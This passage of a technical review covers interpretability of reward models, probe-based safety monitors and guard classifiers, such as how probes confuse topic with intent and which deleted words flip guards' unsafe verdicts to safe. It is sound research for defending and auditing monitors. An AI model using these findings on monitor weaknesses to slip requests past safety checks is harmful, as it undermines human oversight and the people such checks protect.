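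A small steering experiment took one feature, described as refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, and multiplied it by five. This raised the rewards of 20 preferred responses about safety by 1.04 on average and those of 20 chat responses by 0.02, so the feature evidently affects the reward where it is active. The paper reports that the rejected response's reward stayed the same in one pair. An average over the rejected responses would show whether that is typical, and a comparison with other active features would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

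### SARM: a reward that is a sum of features

Instead of analysing a finished reward model, researchers can build one whose score is a sum of features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM. They first train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in the hope of finding features of whole sentences. They then discard the decoder and all the layers above, and attach a new head to the encoder's output:

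r = Σ_i z_i w_i

Preference training adjusts the weights w_i and the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stays frozen. For the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's rules give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The sum has no error term because the head takes the features as input, not a copy of the activation.

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, this version scored 73.6, the best result in the comparison. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, an older Skywork model with the full 8-billion-parameter network scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a much higher score, 87.0, for Skywork-V2. A version with a randomly initialised encoder scored 68.4, so pretraining the encoder helps. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary scalar head on the same half of the network, so it doesn't show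 how much the sparse features raise or lower accuracy.

A feature's contribution to the preference between two responses is its weight in this sum times the difference in its activation between them. For example, one feature responds to calculations and programming and has a positive weight, 0.0008. If both answers to a mathematics problem activate this feature equally, it adds the same amount to both rewards, and that amount is part of the prompt's arbitrary offset. The positive weight therefore need not mean that the model prefers mathematical answers.

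Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing a feature's weight changes the intended preference. They chose the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the rewards of good responses to safety prompts rose, and the distribution of all other rewards stayed nearly the same.

Part of this result follows from the formula. If a feature has a weight of 0.0007 and an activation of 200, it contributes 0.14 points, and multiplying the weight by ten must raise the contribution to 1.4. The experiment also shows that this feature is active mostly where it should be. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one feature and show the outcome only as histograms. They also grouped the bad responses to safety prompts with all the responses to other prompts. A rise in the scores of some of those bad responses could go unnoticed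 in the larger group, so the histograms don't establish that the model now prefers safe answers more often. Counting how many safety pairs changed order would show whether it does.

### SparseRM: features as a summary

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small head. It uses published autoencoders to compare how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses. It selects the 128 features whose frequency is higher in preferred responses by the largest margin, and the 128 whose frequency is higher in rejected responses by the largest margin. It then projects the activation of a response's last token onto the directions of these 256 features. The head, a small network with a hidden layer, turns the projections into a score.

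The table shows the accuracy of heads built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with different inputs. The datasets cover safety, adversarial prompts and truthfulness.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto the 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
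| The complete activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions come within 3 points of the selected ones in accuracy, so high accuracy is little evidence that the selected features capture what people prefer. The complete vector is at least as accurate as the selected directions. But when the researchers used the heads to filter training data for a chatbot, the selected directions produced chatbots that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those from the complete vector. They attribute this to the selected features generalizing better to text unlike the training data.

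SparseRM has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of ordinary reward models, but it is harder to interpret than SARM. Its 256 inputs are projections onto feature directions, which are almost never exactly zero even when the feature is inactive, so all of them contribute to every score. The hidden layer then combines them, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. As a result, no feature adds a fixed number of points to the score, and a feature's effect can't be adjusted by changing a single weight, as it can in SARM.

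### Named objectives

ArmoRM produces another kind of readable score, one for each of 19 named objectives. Each objective is named after the ratings used to fit it, so anyone can check the correctness score, for example, against new ratings of correctness.

The name of a score doesn't explain why its value is high. Suppose two answers about the boiling point of water get correctness scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The first may have the right number, or it may only sound more confident. ArmoRM shows that correctness contributed to the reward, but the user still has to explain the correctness score.

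SARM divides the reward more finely than ArmoRM and needs no ratings beyond preference pairs, which Zhang and colleagues count as a major saving. But its features are only numbered at first and have to be named afterwards. The two approaches could be combined. Replacing w_r in the formula for features with w_k, ArmoRM's weight vector for correctness, would divide the correctness score, before the correction for verbosity, into a contribution of z_i (w_k · d_i) from each feature. Riggs and Brinkmann suggested looking for features that affect individual objectives but left this to future work.

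### How features get their names

GPT-4o wrote a description of each SARM feature from texts that activate it. Zhang and colleagues report no human check of these descriptions, and some of their examples look doubtful. A feature labelled "Ethical considerations" is active on advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the label, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature labelled "Derogatory and offensive" is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

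Shi and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people rate 500 randomly chosen features for relevance to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two ratings were the same for over 80% of the features. Because GPT-4o and the people saw the same examples, this agreement shows that GPT-4o judges examples much as people do, but not that a feature behaves the same way on other texts.

The top rating also covers both unsafe content and refusals, which should have opposite effects on a reward. SAFER lists one feature under unsafe behaviour with the label "harmful or unsafe content", but GPT-4o's full description refers to texts that stress avoiding harm. In one of the feature's examples, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may well respond to excessive caution.

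Sun and colleagues give the clearest cases of misleading labels. One feature's automatic description is "references to data structures and functions used in programming", but its strongest examples all contain the asterisks or underscores that Markdown uses for emphasis. Another feature, labelled as highlighting the key attributes of items, responds to the markers for bold text. Someone who relied on the first label might conclude that a reward model favours programming content when it favours bold type. Sun and colleagues could recognise the error because they had found the features with pairs that differed only in formatting.

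Such pairs test a label better than more examples of high activation do. If a feature responds to ethical advice, it should be active on a short ethical warning and inactive on a polite closing line. A label that can't predict such differences is too vague or wrong.

### The layers below the features

Even with perfect labels, SARM's formula describes only the last step of the computation. Half of the original network lies below the features and determines when each one is active. Suppose the feature for ethical considerations adds 0.14 points to an answer's reward. The formula gives that contribution exactly, but if the phrase "feel free to ask" activated the feature, the explanation gives the wrong reason for those points.

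Preference training could make this worse. It changes the lower layers while the encoder stays frozen, so a feature can start responding to something new if that helps the model rank the training pairs. For instance, a feature for careful advice might start responding to long answers. Zhang and colleagues label the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model. However, the autoencoder learned to reconstruct the original language model's activations, and its features may not describe the new activations well.

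Running the same texts through the network before and after preference training would show which features changed their behaviour. Restoring the discarded decoder would measure how well the features still reproduce the activations they come from.

To explain why a feature is active, researchers can treat its activation as another score. Because the activation is a single number, they can divide it among words, rewrite the response and see whether the activation changes, or patch the layers below. In some ways an activation is easier to explain than a reward, because zero clearly means that the feature is off. For the feature labelled "Ethical considerations", a first experiment would be to add "feel free to ask" to a hundred answers about cooking and record how often the feature turns on.

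## Probes as explanations and as monitors

Sparse features come without names, and the labels that language models give them are often doubtful. With a probe, researchers first choose a quality and then test whether a model's activations encode it.

A probe can also serve as a monitor that flags dangerous requests. Its output then affects users, so the probe itself needs explaining.

### Reading qualities from a reward model

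*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of probing tasks for reward models. The tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each has about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses for training and about 1,000 for testing. The easy version has two classes per task, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a third class between them.

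The probe is a single linear layer that takes the vector that normally enters the scalar head, at the last token of the response, and outputs one logit per class. Only the probe's weights change during training, so its accuracy measures how well a linear layer can predict the classes from the finished reward model's vector.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chatbot, averaged 75.2% on the easy tasks, and probes on a reward model built on it averaged 79.6%. Probe scores for harmlessness rose from 80.4% to 90.9%, while those for the other five qualities rose by 2 to 5 points. Most of what the probes detected was therefore in the chatbot before reward-model training.

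The accuracies for complexity and verbosity are hard to interpret because the classes differ in size. In the training data for complexity, 87% of the responses are "basic", so a probe could do well by always predicting "basic". Probes on eleven reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and probes on seven score exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Probes on different networks would rarely have identical scores unless they had mostly learned to predict the most common class.

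To test whether probe accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data. They used each one to train the same chatbot and measured how often the trained chatbot beat the original. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version and the matching win rate was above 0.8. For overall quality, it was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench.

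That makes MRMBench a promising way to choose between reward models, at least similar ones, but it's weaker evidence about how they compute rewards. More preference data could improve both the probes and the chatbots, even if a reward model didn't use some of the qualities the probes detect.

### Explaining a reward by distance

MRMBench also includes a method for explaining individual rewards. For each quality, Huo and colleagues cluster the reward model's vectors for labelled responses and compute the centre of each cluster. They measure the distance from a new response's vector to every centre. A short distance to the harmlessness centres supposedly means that the reward relies heavily on harmlessness.

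This doesn't follow, because the calculation never uses w_r, so replacing the head would change the rewards but not the explanations. Suppose w_r is (1, 0), and two responses have the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 6). Both get a reward of 2. If a harmlessness centre lies at (2, 1), the distances are 1 and 5, so the method would give very different reasons for the two rewards, even though the head computes both from the first entry alone.

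The distances may also reflect topic, because the harmlessness examples come from a safety dataset while the examples for the other five qualities come from a general one. A question about making a pipe bomb lay close to the harmlessness centres, but that may be only because it resembles the other questions in the safety dataset.

The distances were still useful in training. When Huo and colleagues discarded responses that were far from every centre, the chatbot's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% when they discarded none and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. A likely reason is that the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses, and a distance can detect these responses without identifying what the reward depends on.

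### Value neurons in language models

Ordinary language models also carry information about how well they are doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from one layer's activations whether a model would solve a problem. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights in the probe. Predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the inputs, which they call value neurons. (A neuron here is one entry of the residual stream, not a unit inside an MLP.)

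The prediction is only modestly good before the model starts its answer. AUROC, a common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, while question length alone reached 0.62. At the end of a finished answer, AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

A second probe predicts sudden changes in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues measured these changes by having the model finish its solution many times from the end of each paragraph and comparing the success rates before and after it. They call the most important inputs to this probe dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. Using the probe to choose among four possible next steps gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with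 66.1% for random choices.

Xu and colleagues tested whether value neurons affect the model's accuracy by setting the top 1% in one layer to zero and having the model solve the same mathematics problems. Its accuracy before this change was 75.2%. The table gives the average over four experiments, one for each of layers 2 to 5.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
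| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% |
| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |

In layer 2, the same intervention lowered accuracy by 40.2 and 16.0 points on two other reasoning benchmarks, but changed it by only +3.6 and −3.0 points on two factual recall tests. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

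The interventions show that these entries matter for solving problems, which a probe alone cannot show. But zeroing an entry removes all the information it carries, so the drop in accuracy may have little to do with its information about success. Long solutions also give an error more chances to spread than short factual answers do. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say the selected entries may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. However, zeroing entries chosen by several measures of unusual size lowered accuracy much less, by at most 9.4 points on the first benchmark.

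### When a readable quality doesn't affect the reward

A linear head's score depends on only one direction of a vector with thousands of entries. For example, suppose h has just two entries, politeness changes only the first, and w_r is (0, 1). A probe can then detect politeness perfectly even though politeness has no effect on the reward.

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, give evidence that the final vectors of real reward models contain information about quality that the scores don't provide. They describe opposite responses that received similar scores although their vectors were clearly different. When training a chatbot, they moved each response's reward towards the rewards of responses with similar vectors. The chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 36.3% to 42.9%. Moving all rewards towards their average gave only 36.4%,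 and shuffling the vectors among the responses made the results worse than ordinary training.

A successful probe needs further checks before it can explain a reward. One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. If it scores as well as it does with the real labels, its accuracy comes from something other than the quality being probed. On MRMBench's complexity task, this control would probably score about 91% because the classes are unequal in size.

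### Comparing directions

Comparing the probe's weight vector with w_r can give the wrong answer about whether a property affects the reward. Suppose making a response longer raises the first entry of h by 1 and the second by 0.5, and only length affects the first entry. A probe with weights (1, 0) predicts length perfectly. If w_r is (0, 2), the two vectors are perpendicular, which suggests that length has no effect on the reward, but making the response longer raises the reward by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

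The probe's weights show how to read a quality, which can differ from how the activations change with it. The second is what matters here, and the difference between the average vectors of long and short responses estimates it. In the example, this difference is (1, 0.5), and its dot product with w_r is the correct 1. In general,

w_r · (μ_long − μ_short) = average reward of long responses − average reward of short responses

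where μ stands for a group's average vector. The comparison thus gives the same number as scoring both groups and subtracting the averages. Like that simpler comparison, it isolates the effect of length only if the responses come in pairs that differ in nothing else.

*BiasReducer* uses a version of this comparison for qualities that vary by degree. Let z be the probe's reading of an attribute, and let C be the covariance of h with z, a vector that shows how each entry of h varies with the reading. Because the head is linear, w_r · C equals the covariance between the reward and the reading. The method edits the head by

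w_new = w_r − λ (w_r · C / C · C) C

With λ = 1, the new reward has no covariance with the reading on the data used to compute C. In practice, the method uses the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount. It also selects which attributes to correct on a new dataset without using the preference labels. Combining several such edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for further training with an existing method for reducing bias.

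### Removing the direction

The remaining check is to remove the direction from the activations and score the responses again. Fein and colleagues did this for expressions of uncertainty, using pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the removal, all five reward models preferred wrong answers stated directly over the same answers stated with doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

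Removing the direction reduced both effects. Each model then tended to prefer the direct version on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and the doubtful version on questions where it didn't. This is good evidence that the direction contributed to the penalty for doubt and that other parts of the vector carried information about whether the answer was right.

At the last layer, removal and comparison are closely related. If p is the direction, scaled to length 1, removing it changes the reward by −(p · h)(w_r · p), which is zero if p and w_r are perpendicular. In the example about length, removing the direction of the probe's weights, (1, 0), would therefore not change the reward, while removing the direction of (1, 0.5) would eliminate the effect of length. Removing a direction at a middle layer tests more, because later layers can turn the information into a form that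 affects the reward.

A null result needs careful interpretation. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models encode the same bias along several directions, so removing one may leave the rest of the effect in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that even successfully correcting one bias can redirect a chatbot's training towards other biases correlated with it, and identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length.

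### Dividing a monitor's score

When a probe serves as a monitor, its output takes the place of the reward, and its weight vector w takes the place of w_r. Kramár and colleagues trace this use to probes that researchers designed only to study what a network represents.

For a linear probe that averages over tokens, the logit is (1/n) Σ w · x_j + b, so token j contributes exactly w · x_j / n. Suppose the message is "kill the Python process", with one token per word:

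| Token | w · x_j | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| "the" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Python" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "process" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Constant b | | −1.5 |
| Logit | | 0.5 |

Three quarters of the total before adding the constant comes from "kill". But each contribution comes from the vector at a token's position, which also contains information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "kill" could be quite different in "the Python process to kill". Deleting the word also wouldn't necessarily lower the logit by 1.5. Even if the other vectors stayed the same, the average would be over three tokens, and the logit would fall by 1.33, to −0.83.

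The same logit also splits exactly into contributions from the attention parts and MLPs up to the probe's layer, as a reward does along w_r. If the probe reads the residual stream directly, there is no normalisation to account for.

Dividing the score among tokens is harder when the probe doesn't use a plain average. If it uses learned attention weights instead, the sum is exact only while those weights stay fixed. If it takes the largest value of each entry across all tokens, we can credit that entry to the token that supplied it, but a small change to the text could move the credit to another token.

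### What the first training step learns

Dividing the score shows where it came from, but not why w points where it does. For that we need to look at the training data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, derive what a linear classifier learns in its first step. Take N harmful examples with activations h⁺_i, N harmless ones with activations h⁻_i, and a probe without a constant. The usual training loss is

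L = −(1/2N) [ Σ log sigmoid(w · h⁺_i) + Σ log sigmoid(−w · h⁻_i) ]

Its gradient with respect to w is

∇L = −(1/2N) [ Σ sigmoid(−w · h⁺_i) h⁺_i − Σ sigmoid(w · h⁻_i) h⁻_i ]

At w = 0, every sigmoid equals one half. A step of size η against the gradient therefore gives

w = (η/4N) [ Σ h⁺_i − Σ h⁻_i ] = (η/4) (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

So the first step points exactly along the difference between the class means. Later steps can turn away from it, because examples that the probe already classifies well then count for less. (If one class is larger, the first step also leans towards or away from the average of all activations.)

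The difference of the means contains everything that differs on average between the classes, whether or not it has to do with harm. Suppose the harmful examples all ask for help with weapons and the harmless ones are all about cooking. The first entry of the activations represents the topic and the second represents the intent to harm. The average vector is (3, 1) for the harmful class and (0, 0) for the harmless one. A probe with weights (3, 1) scores these averages 10 and 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them. A history question about weapons, at (3, 0), scores 9, so the probe flags it. More training on the same examples wouldn't reliably fix this, because topic and intent always occur together in them.

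### What published probes respond to

Simple word statistics can often work about as well as a probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data as probes for malicious requests. The classifiers were competitive with the probes, with accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. Since wording alone separates the datasets, the probes' accuracy on such data can't show whether they use anything beyond wording.

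A stricter test keeps the topic the same. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, in which only one request asks for something harmful. For instance, one might be about adapting malware for an attack and the other about analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them all by hand. The main set has 70 pairs.

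The probes use the difference of class means, computed from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, in five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a further 100 harmful requests. On broad test data, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. The table compares the probes with several alternatives on the 70 pairs. Ranges cover the different models and variants.

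| Classifier | Training data | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Broad | 0.70–0.86 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression and two nonlinear probes | Broad | 0.80–0.89 (logistic only) | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Counts of words or character sequences | Broad | 0.54–0.57 | 73–79% | 66–80% |
| Means corrected for the spread of activations | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.94–0.97 | 87–97% | 13–26% |

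With the broad training data, the probes either blocked most legitimate requests or missed many of the harmful ones. Topic seems to explain much of this, since harmless requests on dangerous topics scored far above ordinary harmless ones. The probes also picked up something about the requested action, because the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But the same threshold applies to all requests, and a harmless request about malware can score above a harmful one on another topic.

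XSTest, a common safety check made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous, did not reveal the problem. The difference-of-means probes blocked at most 1.2% of these requests. The classifiers based on word and character counts blocked at most 4.8%, although they could barely tell the two requests in a pair apart. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognises legitimate requests.

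The activations do contain the missing distinction. When Schwarz trained probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, the AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995. Classifiers trained the same way on word and character counts reached about 0.95, so the two sides of the pairs still differ in wording, and the new probes may rely partly on that. The last row of the table suggests that more varied training data and a correction for the spread of activations help even without matched pairs. Because both changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributes.

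These probes were trained on only 200 examples, so they provide little evidence about the exact error rates of monitors that companies train on much larger collections. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for high-stakes conversations on synthetic data, and the probes still averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on other datasets. This is good evidence that probes can generalise to new kinds of text, but testing on new datasets doesn't hold the topic constant. A developer would need matched pairs to find out whether such a monitor responds to what a user asks for or to the subject of the conversation.

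The format of the input also affects how well probes work. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added an instruction after each text, asking the language model to classify it, and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes worked better on datasets they had not been trained on. The improvement hardly depended on the criterion in the instruction, and even meaningless labels helped. The paper therefore attributes the improvement to the classification format and does not claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself.

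## Explaining safety classifiers and refusals

Someone who reviews a blocked message usually wants to know which words caused the block, and whether the message would have passed without them. An attribution addresses the first question by giving each word a share of the score. To answer the second, the reviewer has to delete the words, score the message again and compare the new score with the classifier's threshold.

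Suppose a message scores 1.2 points above the threshold, and its score is a plain sum in which "attack" contributes 0.9, "virus" 0.8 and "lab" 0.2. Deleting "attack" leaves the message 0.3 points above the threshold, so the classifier still blocks it. Deleting both "attack" and "virus" brings it 0.5 points below, so the pair explains the block, although no single word does. The reviewer should also delete two other words at random for comparison.

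### A guard that labels words

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard model called LEG to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe and mark the unsafe words in it. An encoder produces a vector for each token. One head averages these vectors using learned attention weights and classifies the prompt from the result. A second head uses each token's vector to label that token safe or unsafe. The largest version has 304 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 59 milliseconds for a Llama Guard model with a billion parameters.

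Safety datasets usually label whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu had GPT-4o-mini produce the word labels. They asked it about every prompt twice, once assuming that the prompt was safe and once assuming that it was unsafe. If both answers agreed with the prompt's true label, the researchers kept the words that appeared in both. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, the shared words were "hack" and "steal personal data". If GPT-4o-mini accepted the false assumption, the prompt got no word labels. The procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

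The opposed questions filter out cases in which GPT-4o-mini merely agrees with the question. The labels still show only what GPT-4o-mini marks as alarming, since it had no access to LEG. A person also labelled 150 of the prompts, and the agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many of the differences were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

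The table gives F1 scores for the largest version on the unsafe class. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME explain a version of the classifier without the word head.

| Dataset | Verdict: LEG | Verdict: no word head | Words: LEG | Words: no verdict head | Words: SHAP | Words: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5% | 87.4% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 45.9% | 31.7% |
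| WildGuardMix | 87.7% | 87.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| ToxicChat | 78.6% | 74.5% | 66.0% | 45.5% | 21.5% | 17.7% |

Adding the word head didn't make the verdicts less accurate. The word labels were less consistent on datasets other than the one used for training. LEG reached 76.9% on AEGIS2.0 after training on WildGuardMix, but only 38.1% on WildGuardMix after training on ToxicChat. In the second case, the model without a verdict head scored higher (47.9%), although the paper states that LEG was consistently ahead.

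The low scores of SHAP and LIME are weak evidence against them. If the classifier relies on a word that GPT-4o-mini didn't list, a correct explanation loses points for naming that word. LEG also has an advantage because it learned from the same kind of labels that the test uses.

### Whether the marked words cause the verdict

LEG's verdict head doesn't take the word labels as input, so nothing in the design forces the verdict to depend on the marked words. Islam and Surdeanu tested the connection by masking the words that LEG most confidently labelled unsafe, then computing the verdict's F1 again:

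| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8% | 66.1% | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0% | 83.9% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| ToxicChat | 79.8% | 70.9% | 63.2% | 56.8% |

On AEGIS2.0, the marked words seem to matter. On WildGuardMix, the verdict keeps most of its accuracy without the top three words, so other parts of the prompts must often be enough for an unsafe verdict. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful, but they didn't mask random words or the words chosen by SHAP and LIME for comparison. Masking the SHAP and LIME words would compare the methods by their effect on the verdict, without using GPT-4o-mini's labels.

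LEG's design also permits a more direct explanation. Let α_i be the attention weight of token i, h_i its vector, and u the verdict head's weights for "unsafe" minus those for "safe". Then

z_unsafe − z_safe = Σ α_i (u · h_i) + constant

With the attention weights held fixed, token i contributes exactly α_i (u · h_i). In "How to kill someone?", u · h_i might be 6 at "kill" and 4 at "someone", with attention weights of 0.05 and 0.5. "Kill" would then contribute 0.3 and "someone" 2.0, even if the word head marked only "kill". Comparing the marked words with these contributions would show whether the two heads rely on the same positions. As with a probe, though, the vector at "someone" also carries information from the rest of the sentence.

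### Evidence spread over a conversation

In a long conversation, a message that looks harmless alone may get its meaning from earlier ones. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) introduces MTAG-Probe, a model designed to find which of the user's turns and words led to an unsafe outcome. Despite its name, MTAG-Probe is a separate network of 397 million parameters that reads the text, not a probe on a chatbot's activations.

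Its evidence labels come from experiments. Subramanian and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot had given an unsafe answer, and replaced one turn or phrase with neutral text such as "the general topic being discussed". The chatbot then answered again, with the user's other turns unchanged, and a language model scored how unsafe the result was. The replaced text counted as strong evidence if this score fell by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40. They discarded an experiment if rerunning the original conversation didn't reproduce it exactly.

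These labels have a firmer basis than a language model's judgment of which words look dangerous. But they record what affected the chatbot's answer, and a guard may rely on different words in the same conversation, so Subramanian and colleagues also tested the evidence on guards. The table shows how often deleting 15% of the user's words changed an unsafe result to a safe one. The first column covers 182 conversations, and the columns for Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma cover 926 and 1,029 conversations from another dataset. For the last column, the chatbot wrote new answers to 99 conversations.

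| Deleted words | MTAG-Probe's verdict | Llama Guard's verdict | ShieldGemma's verdict | Chatbot's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by MTAG-Probe | 48.4% | 50.6% | 28.7% | 84.3% |
| Random passages in the turns it selected | 44.0% | | | |
| From turns ranked by masking each one | 36.8% | | | |
| Random words | 11.2% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 49.5% |
| Ranked by a list of dangerous terms | 1.1% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 33.5% |
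| From the last user turn | 2.2% | | | |

Most of the effect on MTAG-Probe's verdict comes from finding the right turns. Within those turns, choosing specific words adds only 4.4 points over choosing random passages, so a reviewer should trust a highlighted turn more than a highlighted phrase. The 84.3% figure for new answers should be compared with the control, where deleting random words made about half of the answers safe.

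The result for Llama Guard is the most useful for explaining existing guards, since MTAG-Probe ranked the words without access to Llama Guard. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of deleting each turn and scoring the conversation again with Llama Guard itself. It also covers only the 926 of 8,057 harmful conversations that Llama Guard caught.

Subramanian and colleagues separately asked the chatbot and a language model acting as a safety judge to identify the evidence. The chatbot named evidence in 99% of the conversations that had none and the judge in 95%, compared with 29% for MTAG-Probe. Gradients of the chatbot's unsafe answer did poorly at identifying evidence word by word. On a test where a random ranking would get an average precision of about 82.4%, integrated gradients got 82.5%, gradient times input 85.0% and MTAG-Probe 98.8%. MTAG-Probe had the advantage of training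 on the same kind of evidence labels.

Two people also read the 182 unsafe conversations, and both judged 117 of them at least partly unsafe. In 99.1% of these, MTAG-Probe highlighted text in turns that each person considered essential, so the highlights are plausible as well as influential. But they are not very stable, since rewording the user's turns without changing their meaning lowered the F1 for finding evidence turns from 61.9% to 46.9%.

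### Overlap with reference quotations

TRACE, the benchmark for guards' evidence, does not use a deletion test. Wu and colleagues evaluated the verdicts of 18 guards, but only four of the guards explain their verdicts. To produce the reference evidence, Wu and colleagues had three large language models each label a text and copy out a passage that supported the label. They kept a passage if the model that chose it agreed with the majority label and the passage appeared word for word in the text. People supplied evidence only when no passage met both conditions.

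The score for one text is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the guard's evidence + words in the reference)

The four guards averaged between 9.5% and 14.9%. These scores are low, but long explanations can lower the score considerably. If a guard's 54-word explanation includes all six words of a reference, the overlap is 12/60, or 20%. A guard that describes the right passage in its own words also loses points.

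Overlap measures plausibility because its formula doesn't take into account how the guard reached its verdict. Even a faithful explanation can score zero. For example, the first version of HaloGuard judged replies largely by the prompt, so an accurate explanation of its verdict on a reply would have quoted the prompt, where there would be no reference evidence. Researchers could test whether each quoted passage affected a guard's verdict by deleting the passage, running the guard again, and comparing the result with that of deleting another passage of the same length.

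### Turning a refusal into a number

A chatbot that refuses a request produces text and no harm score, so researchers have to choose a number to explain. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, used the first token of the answer and computed

logit("Sorry") − logit("Okay")

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Sorry" to the probability of "Okay". It compares two words, like the score for a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The guard's instructions fix its two words, but a chatbot can begin its reply with any word, so the researchers choose the pair.

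Yang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to this margin in ordinary chatbots, and to its reverse in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On a request for dangerous instructions, the method assigned most of the credit for a reasoning model's "Okay" to words that give the task its structure. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model's focus on the task favours "Okay".

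However, they found that these reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. An explanation of "Okay" therefore describes how the model starts to reason and gives little information about whether it will comply. The choice between the two openings can also distort the credits. In the final layer of one model, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45. If a word in the prompt moved half of the probability of "Okay" to "Alright", the margin of "Okay" over "Sorry" would fall by 0.69, and the word would seem to favour refusal although it only changed the opening.

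"Sorry" can be a poor choice of refusal token for ordinary chatbots too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B opened 87 of 91 refusals with "I'm sorry, but I", where "sorry" is the third token. For Llama 3 8B, *SDialog* (2025) reports a probability of 0.95 for "I" as the first token after harmful requests. If "Sorry" and "Okay" each had a probability of 0.01 there, their margin would be zero, which would suggest that refusal and compliance were equally likely, even though the margin of "I" over "Okay" would be 4.6. Elsewhere in their study, Yang and colleagues used "Sure" and "I" to locate attention heads involved in refusal, so their two analyses explain different quantities.

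Using groups of words reduces this problem. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) computes

G = log Σ_(i in R) e^(z_i) − log Σ_(j in C) e^(z_j)

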